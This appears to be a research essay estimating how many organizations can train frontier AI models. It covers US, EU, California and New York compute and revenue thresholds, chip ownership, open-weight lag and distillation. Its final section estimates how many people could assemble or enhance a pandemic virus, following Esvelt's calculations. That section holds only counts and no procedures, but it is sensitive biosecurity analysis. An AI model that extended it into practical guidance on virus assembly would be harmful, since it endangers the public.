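In September 2024, the US Commerce Department published an estimate based on compute. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys industries that matter to national defense, proposed that AI developers and cloud providers report to it every quarter (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

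The formal notice, in the Federal Register (2024), set two reporting thresholds. A company would have to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to start within six months. It would also have to report if it had, or planned to acquire, a cluster of closely connected chips with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds correspond to roughly the same scale of activity.

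The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. The notice doesn't explain why the range is so wide.

The model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the number of developers above it could easily have been zero. The cluster threshold could also apply to cloud companies that rent out chips and train no large models themselves. The notice gives a single range for both thresholds and does not make clear whether a company had to exceed one or both.

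The Bureau also had information it could not publish. In January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, under the Defense Production Act, which generally makes the answers confidential. The notice instead cites the public search by Rahman and colleagues for its claim about the models in use. A narrow range might have revealed something about particular companies' plans, though the notice doesn't give this as a reason.

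The Bureau also did not need a precise figure. The estimate appears in a passage on whether the rule would burden small businesses, where the Bureau only had to show that every affected company was large. Elsewhere the notice budgets 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for all new respondents, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That budget would make no sense if there were none, so the Bureau evidently expected some companies to report, and zero was more of a lower limit than a best guess.

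The estimate covered only US persons, which included American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. The Bureau expected the number of companies to grow but noted that raising the thresholds over time might limit the increase.

The rule never took effect. It was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final version. A few weeks later xAI released Grok-3, which exceeded the model threshold more than fourfold, so the number of companies above the threshold could no longer be zero. California and later New York still adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations.

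### Legal definitions in 2025 and 2026

The legal tests now in force or recently proposed use compute, revenue, spending or a combination.

| Law or bill | Test for the strictest duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53, as introduced to cover large developers in mid-2025 | A model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $100 million |
| California SB 53, final version | A model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
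| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Over $5 million spent training one model and over $100 million training all models |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 version | A model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
| Michigan bill, 2025 | Over $100 million spent training one model within 12 months |

The EU's threshold is the broadest of the compute-based thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a provider fails to notify the Commission,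 the Commission can still designate the model as posing a systemic risk, under the article reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Epoch AI's list of 12 developers is a reasonable first guess at whom this rule covers, but the two groups may differ because the Act applies to providers that place their models on the European market, wherever they are based. A Chinese or Saudi developer that sells only at home would be on Epoch AI's list but would not be covered by the Act.

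The signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice are a worse guide to how many organizations train frontier models. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) reported that the Commission published their names in August 2025. More than two dozen had signed, many of them small European companies far below 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Meta has trained models above that level but declined to sign.

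California's law, in force since January 2026, sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while the others have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new frontier model.

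The legal meaning of "frontier model" can differ greatly from the ordinary one. The legislative analysis of the bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of frontier models. Two of the four probably don't meet the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches it only at the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for training compute, and DeepSeek-R1 took far less.

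New York adopted nearly the same definition by amending its own law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the original text with a version aligned with California's law.

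New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay below it by moving compute from pretraining to later stages. It also limits developers to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government laboratory would not be a frontier developer under these definitions even if it trained the world's largest model.

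Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Compute, revenue and spending

In 2025, *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet California's definition, when the revenue test was still $100 million. Epoch AI's numerical estimates also put two developers above 10^26 FLOP, xAI and, speculatively, Anthropic.

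Raising the revenue test to $500 million probably exempted none of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn much more than that. Both states count the revenue of affiliates, so xAI's own sales matter less now that it is part of SpaceX.

The revenue test would matter more for a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. It could train a model as large as Grok-3 and still face only the lighter duties. Once its revenue for a calendar year passed $500 million, it would become a large frontier developer the following January, even without training a new model. The test is a reasonable way to protect young companies from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of who can build dangerous models because a company's revenue is a weak guide to what its models can do.

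Spending tests could catch some developers that compute tests miss. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, the $5 million in New York's 2025 version would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and the $100 million in the Michigan bill would buy 1.4 × 10^26. But New York's requirement of $100 million in total spending would still have excluded a small company with one efficient model.

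A fixed spending threshold also corresponds to more compute each year as chips improve, so it works somewhat like a rising compute threshold. But outsiders can rarely check what a company spent, and the company has some freedom in deciding which experiments and salaries to count toward a particular model. Revenue is much easier to verify, especially for publicly traded companies.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change who was covered. The number of covered companies will probably rise if lawmakers leave the compute threshold at 10^26, but it could stay small if they raise the threshold as models grow.

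### A public register in New York

New York will soon publish an official list of large frontier developers, which the other estimates lack. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires these developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The state must publish the names of those that have filed.

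The registration website opened on November 10, 2026, and developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. Google and xAI very likely must too, given their resources and xAI's two models above 10^26 FLOP, which would bring the total to at least four.

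The register will count frontier developers more accurately than frontier models, as Anthropic's case shows. One model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But most of its recent models reportedly did not exceed that threshold, so they would not legally be frontier models, however capable they were.

The register will omit smaller companies that have crossed the compute threshold, developers with no business in New York, and any company that wrongly decides it is exempt. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". Reputation and the law's other fines probably give companies a stronger reason to comply. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state's attorney general had created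 a team to enforce the law.

### The estimates in order

| Date | Source | Who counts | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 (history) | Tamkin and colleagues | Has a model like GPT-3 | 1, with others six to nine months behind | DeepMind had a better model by December 2020 but published it a year later |
| 2022 (history) | Rethink Priorities | Could repeat GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute | 3–7 | GPT-3's level of compute became common |
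| July 2023 to July 2024 (history) | White House | Made voluntary commitments | 7, then 15, then 16 | Federal officials turned to compute thresholds |
| May 2024 (history) | Seoul summit | Made voluntary commitments | 16 | Four more companies joined |
| September 2024 (history) | Federal Register | US company above the model and cluster thresholds | 0–15 | The rule lapsed, but states adopted its model threshold |
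| 2025 | *SB 53 FAQs* | Publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, with revenue above $100 million | 2 | California raised the revenue test |
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI | Has trained a model of at least 10^25 FLOP | 12 | The list had no newer models as of November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Chip Dispatch | Must register in New York | 2 named, as examples | The state will publish the names of those that file |

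Each row uses a different definition, so the fall from 16 companies in 2024 to two in 2025 doesn't mean that developers disappeared. The last three estimates that use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP are the best to compare. In September 2024, possibly no developer had passed that threshold. Two or three had in 2025, depending on whose evidence one accepts, and probably at least four have now. Such growth is expected when the threshold is fixed and compute is rising.

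### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Counting developers by what their models can do gives a different result. A narrow count includes only the developers of the strongest public models. A broader count adds developers whose best public model is about as good as the leaders' best models were a year earlier.

Three companies meet the narrower definition: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with Gemini 4. In late 2022, Cottier also treated three developers as the leaders: OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Google already owned DeepMind, which it merged with its own AI laboratory in 2023. Counted by parent company, the number of leaders has risen only from two to three in four years, with the addition of Anthropic, although the field has grown greatly.

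Deciding which developers belong in the broader group takes more judgment, because no single test covers every developer and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. xAI belongs in the group. According to International Business Times UK, Elon Musk said in November 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he expected the next version to pass it within months.

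Moonshot has the strongest claim among the Chinese laboratories to training frontier models. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with downloadable weights on an independent index in early December. The best of these models trail the leading models by some months. Alibaba says that its Qwen4-Max rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg. That may be somewhat generous, but Alibaba is probably within a year of the leaders. DeepSeek was already close to the American leaders in 2025 and probably still trains frontier models, though there is less recent evidence for it.

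Amazon is a borderline case. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. At the current pace of progress, that 20-point gap could well amount to less than a year of development, but one company's test of one skill isn't enough to establish that. Mistral is even harder to place. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral had released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, but size is weak evidence of ability. Meta probably also counts as a frontier developer, because it has the money, the chips and a long record of building large models.

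| Definition | Developers | Number | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest public models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 | Roughly steady since 2022 |
| Within about a year of them | The same three, plus Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI; probably also Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral | 6–10 | Up since 2022, probably about level since 2025 |

The broader group has clearly grown since 2022, when Meta needed 23 months to match GPT-3 and few organizations besides OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were within a year of the best models. The change since 2025 is less certain because most of these ten developers already had competitive models then. Amazon is the most likely newcomer. ByteDance and Zhipu AI, both on Epoch AI's list in 2025, might bring the total to 12.

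The group would be smaller if unreleased models counted, since the leading companies have stronger models than they have made public. A developer ten months behind the best public model could be well over a year behind the best unreleased one. The group would also be smaller under the legal definitions of a frontier developer in California and New York. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3% of the compute threshold in those definitions, so unless the newest Chinese models took vastly more, their developers can fall outside the definitions while being only months behind the frontier.

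## Organizations that could train a frontier model but have not

Some organizations could train a frontier model but never have. Estimating their number requires identifying which organizations have enough money, chips, skilled staff and data. An organization needs all four, so the total can't exceed the number that have enough of whichever is scarcest.

### What one frontier run takes

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. A developer would need about 114,000 H100s running continuously to finish such a run in three months, or about 57,000 to finish it in six.

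That is roughly the cost of renting the chips. Building the data center costs far more. The largest known data center, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per chip, a site big enough to train Grok 4 in three months would cost about $5.7 billion.

The $490 million also leaves out the experiments before the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, developing Grok 4 took about $5 billion of compute. An organization could spend much less by copying what had already worked for others.

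### Money

By a rough count, more than 500 organizations could pay for a $490 million training run, not counting start-ups that could raise the money from investors. The world's 500 largest companies by revenue each take in more than $30 billion a year, so the run would cost any of them less than 2% of annual sales. Around 30 countries have economies larger than $500 billion, and two or three dozen sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of states, probably hold more than $50 billion each. If the run cost $5 billion, many of the 500 companies could not afford it, since that is a sixth of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

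States and their funds usually enter AI through companies. Saudi Aramco, which is mostly owned by the Saudi state, is on Epoch AI's list of developers that have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP. When a fund buys a stake in an existing AI company, that company has more money, but the number of developers stays the same.

### Chips

Far fewer organizations have the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s and Meta 2.3 million, so three or four companies probably owned half of the world's AI compute.

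The remaining 29% comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If other owners held equal lots of 114,000, about 50 of them would have enough to train a model like Grok 4. The true number is surely much smaller, because some owners have far more than 114,000 and many have far less. xAI alone had about 550,000 in its two data centers in Memphis.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* isn't detailed enough to count the organizations that could train a frontier model but have not. It groups all companies based in China into one category, leaves out smuggled chips and assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" customers. It has no separate figure for governments or sovereign funds, though outside investors partly own some of the data centers it attributes to technology companies.

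A list of chip owners also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, which own very few chips and rent the rest from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 615,000. If OpenAI could have used all its chips for one training run, it would have matched the computation used to train Grok 4 in about six days. Two years earlier, with about 103,000 H100-equivalents, it would have needed more than three months.

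At least eight organizations clearly own or rent enough chips: the five large owners, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA and ByteDance probably have enough too, since Epoch AI had already judged in its search for large models that both had the hardware for very large training runs. Alibaba, Huawei and CoreWeave are also likely candidates, because Alibaba runs a big cloud business, Huawei makes its own AI chips and CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI. That brings the total to about 13.

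Some of these organizations rely on the same chips. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The 13 organizations might not all be able to train a model of this size at once without taking chips away from their customers.

The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. The other 10 million or so could in theory have supported more than 80 simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size. But few of those chips were idle. Companies were using them to choose advertisements, generate images and run other AI models, and a newcomer would have had to outbid them. By May 2026, tight supply had raised the hourly price of renting chips by about 30% since the start of the year.

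### Skilled staff and data

Training on 100,000 chips is hard even for an organization that has them, because its engineers must keep the chips busy and know which methods work at that scale. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that leading developers have become reluctant to publish those methods, which now spread mainly when employees change companies.

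Past models are the best public evidence of who has the staff to train a frontier model. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, all but Inflection, which lost most of its employees to Microsoft, probably still do. Microsoft therefore counts too, as do Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is among the strong models that *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares with Moonshot's newest. That makes 17 organizations, though a team that has built one large model could still fail at a much larger one.

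A lack of training data probably rules out few of these organizations. DeepSeek and Moonshot each gathered about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026, but a shortage would affect the largest training runs first.

Data from users is harder to get, because a newcomer starts with no users, while OpenAI has around a billion. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies with closed models could gain a lead by training directly on user feedback. If such training becomes important, data could limit newcomers much more than it does now.

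### The overlap

| Requirement | Test | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $490 million for the final run | More than 500 |
| Data | About 15 trillion tokens | At least the 17 below |
| Skilled staff | Has built a large, competitive model or hired a team that did | About 17 |
| Chips | Controls 114,000 H100-equivalents | 8, probably about 13 |
| All four | | 7, probably about 11 |

Seven organizations have both the chips and a competitive model of their own: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and NVIDIA probably bring the number to 11. Oracle and CoreWeave are not counted because they have the chips but have not built a competitive model.

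Most of the 11 are already at or near the frontier. The exceptions are ByteDance, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so only about four organizations could train a frontier model today but are not at or near the frontier. Of these, only Microsoft is missing from Epoch AI's list.

The result doesn't depend much on using Grok 4 as the test. One commentator guesses that the largest training run of 2026 will use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.6 times as much as Grok 4. At the same efficiency, that would take almost 300,000 H100s for three months and cost about $1.3 billion. The seven would still qualify, but the other four would be less certain to.

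The deadline affects the count more. DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Saudi Aramco, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI have the staff, but public records don't clearly show that they control enough chips. If all six rented or bought the chips they lacked, the count would rise to 17. The Chinese companies among them would have to get around American export controls, perhaps by renting chips abroad. Given two years, a rich organization could also hire a team from scratch. xAI, founded in 2023, did so and carried out the largest known training run in 2025. Few of the 500 organizations with enough money have shown interest in doing the same.

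### Cheaper access and better performance

Training a model as good as last year's best is much easier than training this year's best. Pilz and colleagues describe the relationship with two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as developers find better methods. Progress in either has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organizations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model each year, including for the organizations with the largest budgets.

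Image recognition shows how fast training costs can fall. The computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 13-fold in two years and 160-fold in four. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

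Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company and an individual. The larger company is the first to train a model with a new ability. The smaller company can do so some years later and eventually the individual can too, but by then the larger company has moved on to abilities that neither can afford. As with compute thresholds, the number of actors that can reach a fixed level of performance keeps growing, while the number at the frontier may stay the same.

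Both effects were visible in December 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek's model came out five months later and used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. That much compute would cost about $4 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, and would take roughly 1,000 H100s three months. Ten days after DeepSeek released its model, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7.

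This comparison probably exaggerates how fast the cost was falling, because Grok 4 may have been an unusually inefficient model and DeepSeek is an unusually efficient developer. The $4 million figure also excludes the cost of experiments and whatever DeepSeek learned from other companies' models.

The leaders don't always keep their advantage. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves accuracy much, and everyone else has caught up. The same could happen with a dangerous ability. If a somewhat weaker model can already cause serious harm, the leaders' better model may not help much unless they can use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of finding and fixing software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them.

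### The lag of open-weight models

An organization can download a model instead of training one. Some developers publish their models' weights, or parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or change those models, and the developers can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from two months to more than a year. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released.

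The lag is smallest when a model is released and grows until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. It found a lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares models on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds a lag of four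 to seven months on the institute's own tests of hacking skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest range, saying that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. That looks too long for the best open models of late 2026, at least on public tests. For most purposes, a lag of 4 to 8 months behind the best public models is a reasonable estimate.

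A model of this size is free to download but costs money to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 38 H100s. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $76 an hour, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for many companies and universities.

### Distillation and further training

Developers can also use a stronger model to improve their own without having its weights. In distillation, they give questions or tasks to a "teacher" model, collect its answers and train a weaker "student" model on them. Many developers around the world do this, and it isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

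AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how small such a project can be. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

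The project combined distillation with further training of a model that another developer had released. American companies also further train other developers' models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models. Further training can also change a model substantially. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only three months earlier.

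Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture. The commentary adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defenses against distillation.

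The timing counts somewhat against the American view. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. A developer that depended mainly on American output should have fallen further behind once access became harder. But two releases are very little evidence, and Moonshot could have kept using answers it had already collected. New architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, because a company can design its own model and still train it on another's answers. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Distillation has probably helped a good deal, especially in the later stages of training, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

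Distillation cannot transfer all of a teacher model's abilities, and the student model's developer still needs chips. A rival or a state could also steal a model's weights and get its abilities without training anything.

### Four levels of capability

These routes lead to very different counts, so it helps to separate training a frontier model from three easier things.

| Level | What it takes | Rough number |
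|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | About $500 million for the final run, 114,000 H100s for three months and an expert team | 7–11 organizations now, perhaps 17 with more chips |
| Match last year's best model | A few million dollars for an efficient final run, about 1,000 H100s for three months and an expert team | About 9 organizations by May 2026; probably a few dozen could |
| Adapt a released model | Some rented chips, a few thousand good examples and ordinary machine learning skills | Probably many thousands of organizations |
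| Use a model | A phone or computer | Around a billion people for OpenAI alone |

The count of nine at the second level comes from Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of spring 2025, scores 147.3 on it. By late May 2026, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI all had models that scored at least as high, and DeepSeek was less than a point below. The figure of a few dozen is a guess based on how little money and hardware an efficient training run now takes. It isn't in the hundreds because expert staff are harder to find. The figure for adapting models is also a guess, though a safe one if a university team can do it with 10,750 examples.

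The people and organizations at the lower levels partly depend on those at the top. If the leading companies stopped training better models, others could keep distilling the existing ones but would soon have no stronger model to distill. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers likewise warned that their own method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Stopping the leaders would therefore also slow many of the followers, though it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

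## Counting the people who could assemble or enhance a virus

Outsiders can count AI developers because training a large model leaves evidence, such as data centers, chip purchases and products. The skill to assemble a virus leaves almost no evidence until somebody uses it. Esvelt therefore started with people with doctorates, whom governments count, and estimated how many of them have the skill.

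### From two million doctorates to 5,000

For his 2021 calculation, he started with records from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, of more than two million doctorates in the life sciences and bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty of the people who earned them had some training in cell culture, keeping animal or human cells alive in the laboratory. He also assumed that one in twenty of the people with that training were skilled and practiced enough to assemble a virus by following published instructions.

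2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

Because the calculation multiplies the two shares, errors in them multiply too.

| Share trained in cell culture | Share of those skilled enough | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 20,000 |

If each share could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from 1,250 to 20,000.

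Esvelt cites sources for the number of doctorates but not for the share trained in cell culture or the share skilled enough to assemble a virus. He meant both shares to be cautious estimates, and the first probably is. He later told 80,000 Hours that pretty much everyone in human biomedical research has to do cell culture, which a survey of doctoral programs could check fairly easily. The second share is much harder to check, because somebody would have to ask a sample of trained biologists to try assembling a virus, presumably a harmless one.

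The figure of two million may be too high. Esvelt says that American universities award 25 such doctorates a day, which at a constant rate comes to about 270,000 over 30 years. He later estimated that the United States trains about a third of the world's scientists who can work with viruses. If it also awarded a third of all doctorates in these fields, the world total would be about 820,000, and applying the same two shares would leave only about 2,050 people. The American share of these doctorates may well be smaller than a third, so the OECD figure could still be right. But even the best-documented input could be off by a factor of two.

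A 30-year window also includes people who left the laboratory long ago and have lost the skill, but the calculation leaves out technicians and students.

### Copying a virus and making a worse one

To have a pandemic weapon, the 5,000 people would also need to know of a virus that would cause a pandemic. In 2021 Esvelt believed that nobody knew of one, so he put the number of actors with such a weapon at zero.

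That number could quickly rise from zero to thousands. If researchers identified such a virus and published its genetic sequence, everyone who already had the skill to copy it would immediately be able to do so. The closest parallel in AI is the release of a model's weights, which gives many people an ability that only one company had previously.

Far fewer actors could find a virus capable of causing a pandemic than could assemble one. Esvelt estimates that only a few hundred of the millions of viruses in nature could cause a pandemic. By 2021, leading scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for them without finding a truly credible threat. Esvelt doubted that terrorists or small states could manage the search on their own. In 2022 he counted fewer than a dozen powerful nations that had funded this kind of research.

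Enhancing a virus is also research, which affects how many people could do it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Esvelt explained that most experiments in biology fail because nobody knows beforehand what will work, whereas someone following detailed instructions is repeating what has already worked. He argued that virologists who remember spending years on a new method are right that research is hard, but that their experience doesn't show how hard it is to follow instructions for an established method.

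He gives no number for the people who could enhance a virus. The number must be far below 5,000 if it counts people working alone, since someone who can follow instructions can't necessarily design a research program. Teams or laboratories are probably a better unit for enhancement, and a count could start with those that already do related work.

### From 5,000 to 30,000

Eleven months after the testimony, Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest instructions for assembling a virus. This time he started from virologists instead of all life scientists. American universities had awarded about 2,500 virology doctorates in 20 years. He assumed that at least three times as many scientists in other fields could do the same work, and that the United States trained a third of the world's total.

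2,500 × 4 × 3 = 30,000

Esvelt also gave this figure in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, so the interview isn't an independent estimate. He said that "at least 30,000 people" could assemble an influenza virus, which is a stronger claim than the "perhaps 30,000" in his paper.

Esvelt's estimates of 5,000 and 30,000 used different methods and counted people capable of different acts, so the increase doesn't mean that six times as many people had learned the skill within a year. The 5,000 could assemble most known viruses for which instructions exist, while the 30,000 could assemble the easiest ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the number at a few thousand for some harder viruses and at most a couple of hundred for one of the hardest. His estimates differ by a factor of about 150 depending on the virus.

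The newer calculation does not include a separate share for skill. Esvelt multiplies the number of virologists by four to include everyone in other fields, which he assumes more than makes up for virologists who lack the skill, such as many who study viruses of plants or bacteria. That multiplier is his own judgment, and a multiplier of two would give 15,000 people instead of 30,000. To get 30,000 from the two million doctorates in his original calculation, he would have had to raise both shares from one in twenty to about one in eight.

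Esvelt (2024) used a vaguer figure than he had earlier, telling a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that "thousands of skilled individuals" could create infectious viruses. He cited his 2022 paper instead of making a new calculation.

He also said these included viruses "thought likely to cause pandemics". This seems to conflict with the zero in his 2021 testimony and with the Asterisk interview, in which he said no known virus would cause a new pandemic. He did not announce a new discovery, and he said the one virus he discussed at length might or might not cause a pandemic today. Probably only his wording changed, so the 2024 testimony is weak evidence that the number of people with access to a credible pandemic weapon had risen from zero to thousands.

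### Skills that people don't learn from instructions

Critics of these estimates doubt that published instructions are enough. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentoring and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a program's success depends less on access to published science than on tacit knowledge and an organization that lets specialists share it.

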